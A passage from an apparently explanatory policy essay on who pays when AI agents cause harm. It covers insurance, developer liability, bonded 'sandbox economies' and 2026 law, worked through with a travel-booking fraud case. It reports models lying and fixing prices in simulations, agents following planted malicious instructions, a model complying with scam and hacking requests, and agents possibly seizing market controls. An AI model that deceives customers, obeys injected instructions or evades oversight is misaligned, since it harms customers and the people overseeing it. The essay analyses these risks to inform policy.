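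Under strict liability, a firm's incentive to be careful stops growing once the damages it could owe exceed its assets. Compulsory insurance would cover victims' losses beyond that point, and insurers could refuse to cover badly run agents. Suppose every firm had to insure against a $600,000 loss. If a careful firm has a 0.1% chance a year of causing one and a careless firm has a 4% chance, fair annual premiums would be $600 and $24,000. Many careless firms would then find it cheaper to test their agents than to pay the higher premium.

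However, the insurer has to be able to tell careful firms from careless ones. If 2% of firms are careless and every firm pays the same, the fair premium is about $1,070. Careful firms then pay almost twice what they should, and careless ones have no financial reason to improve. Insurers would need logs, audits or a record of past incidents to set better prices, so compulsory insurance will work poorly until these exist.

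Insurance policies also usually exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder. A law could make the insurer pay the victims anyway and recover the money from the firm, as many countries do with car insurance.

When several agents contribute to a loss, a court may find it hard to tell whose agent caused it. Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a precedent, because it lets people sue a firm as a single party without identifying the employee at fault. The law could treat some groups of agents similarly. That would be simplest when all the agents worked for one business, and much harder when they belonged to strangers and had hired each other for a single job.

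Governments could also hold developers liable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose presuming developers partly responsible when people maliciously use their systems to cause significant harm. They prefer this to licensing because the best safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept liability as one tool, but point out that the cause of a harm is often unclear and that fear of lawsuits can hold back useful technology.

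Developer liability would also affect open-weight developers unevenly. An American company that publishes weights could owe damages for misuse it cannot see or prevent, so it might stop publishing. A Chinese company with no American assets could keep publishing. There might then be just as many careless operators, with more of them using foreign models.

### Sandbox economies

Another approach is to give agents separate markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. These markets can form by accident or by design, and they can be more or less permeable, depending on how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms that reacted to one another helped cause a sudden fall in share prices. A special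 currency for agents, with some human supervision of its exchange into ordinary money, might keep a similar crash from spreading to the human economy.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for such a market. Every agent, including any created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Small fees on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding others with offers. Before taking on important work, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

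A bond gets round the problem of the firm with no money, because the firm pays in advance. How large it must be depends on how often the overseer catches cheats. Suppose an agent can gain G by cheating, the overseer catches it with probability d, and an agent that gets caught repays the gain and loses its bond B. Cheating is unprofitable on average when

B > G(1 − d)/d

If cheating would gain $50,000 and the overseer catches half of all cheats, a bond just over $50,000 is enough to deter it. If the overseer catches only a fifth, the bond has to exceed $200,000. An honest three-person firm could not afford that, so poor supervision would leave the market to large companies.

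The idea depends on keeping the market separate, but agents are valuable because they can affect the world outside it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. People could approve each payment or message that leaves the market, but agents might produce far more than people could review. Whoever runs the identifiers and circuit breakers would also have a great deal of power, which a company, a government or the agents themselves might seize.

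Owners also need a reason to join. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, because no single actor controls how separate it is from the human economy. The travel firm can already sell to anyone through its own website, so it is unlikely to post a bond voluntarily. The rules are more likely to be adopted in a marketplace or payment network that people already need, because its owner can exclude agents that refuse to follow the rules.

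### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts free and open-source models from some of them. Developers of exempt models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Some models that anyone can download may also not qualify for the exemption because of their licences. The US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

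The travel firm also has duties, because it built the agent and offers it to the public. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Booking holidays is not one of the high-risk uses for which the Act sets its strictest rules. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so victims who lost a deposit would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

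Private companies in the United States may legally use Chinese models, although several government agencies restrict some Chinese AI platforms, CDO Magazine noted in July. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) describes a bill to keep AI from foreign adversaries out of federal agencies. The House committees now want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

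Such a list would help investigators find every product that contains a faulty model, but replacing the model could still take months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, had spent at least $5,000 on each, and thought one of the models would take six months to replace. The ban is less useful against fraud, because a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict how an agent will treat customers. Several American models lied or fixed prices in simulated businesses.

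State laws on the most capable models mostly concern their developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. It is meant for catastrophes, so it would not cover the travel firm or its fraud. American consumer law would, because it forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that a firm meant to deceive.

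China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model run in Portugal, for example. China's policy on releasing models matters more abroad. The House committees say the Chinese government has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricted access, fewer strong open-weight models would become available, though existing copies would remain.

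### Who pays for the travel fraud?

The police in each country see only a few hundred complaints about small sums. The payment company sees all the card payments and the disputes that follow, so it is likely to recognise the pattern first. The table shows what the main parties could do.

| | Can investigators find it? | Can it stop the fraud? | Can victims get money from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel firm | Yes, through its website and bank account | Yes, by switching the agent off | $50,000, shared among everyone it owes |
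| Hosting company | Yes, through the server's address | Only until the firm moves to another host | Unlikely, unless it ignored warnings or broke a legal duty |
| Payment company | Yes | It can freeze card payments to the firm | Yes, for most card payments |
| Model developer | Only if the firm says which model it used | No | Very unlikely |

Suppose 1,200 customers paid by card and 800 by bank transfer. The card customers can dispute the charge, and most will get their $300 back. If all of them do, the payment company has to recover $360,000 from a firm that also owes $240,000 to the other customers. The firm has only $50,000, so each creditor gets about 8 cents on the dollar. The payment company loses $330,000, and the customers who paid by bank transfer get $25 each.

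That loss gives payment companies a strong reason to check small merchants and hold back part of their takings, even without a law on AI. Governments could extend the same incentive to bank transfers, as Britain did for domestic ones in October 2024. British banks must now reimburse most victims of fraud by domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. Similar rules for transfers between countries would help more of the firm's customers than a new duty on the model's developer. Such rules would probably also lead banks to refuse some honest small businesses that look risky.

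Winning a judgment is easier than collecting the money. Brazil's consumer code already makes businesses strictly liable for defective services, so a Brazilian customer might win without showing that the firm was careless. She would then have to get a Portuguese court to recognise the judgment, which would cost her far more than $300. Insurance would solve her problem if Portugal made it compulsory and the policy covered customers abroad.

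The firm might also claim that an outsider planted instructions telling the agent to take the deposits. Some models are vulnerable to this. In June, CNAS (2026) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Without logs, nobody may ever find out what happened. Under strict liability, the firm would still have to pay its customers, but it could try to recover the money from the attacker.

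Deliberate criminals would be much harder to reach. They would register the company under a false name, ask for payment in cryptocurrency and leave no money behind. The model might not refuse to help them either. According to CNAS, one DeepSeek model complied with every request US government testers made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Investigators could still ask the hosting company to shut down the server and cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze the money, if they acted before the criminals moved both. If the agent was running on stolen computers, the owners of those computers would be victims too.
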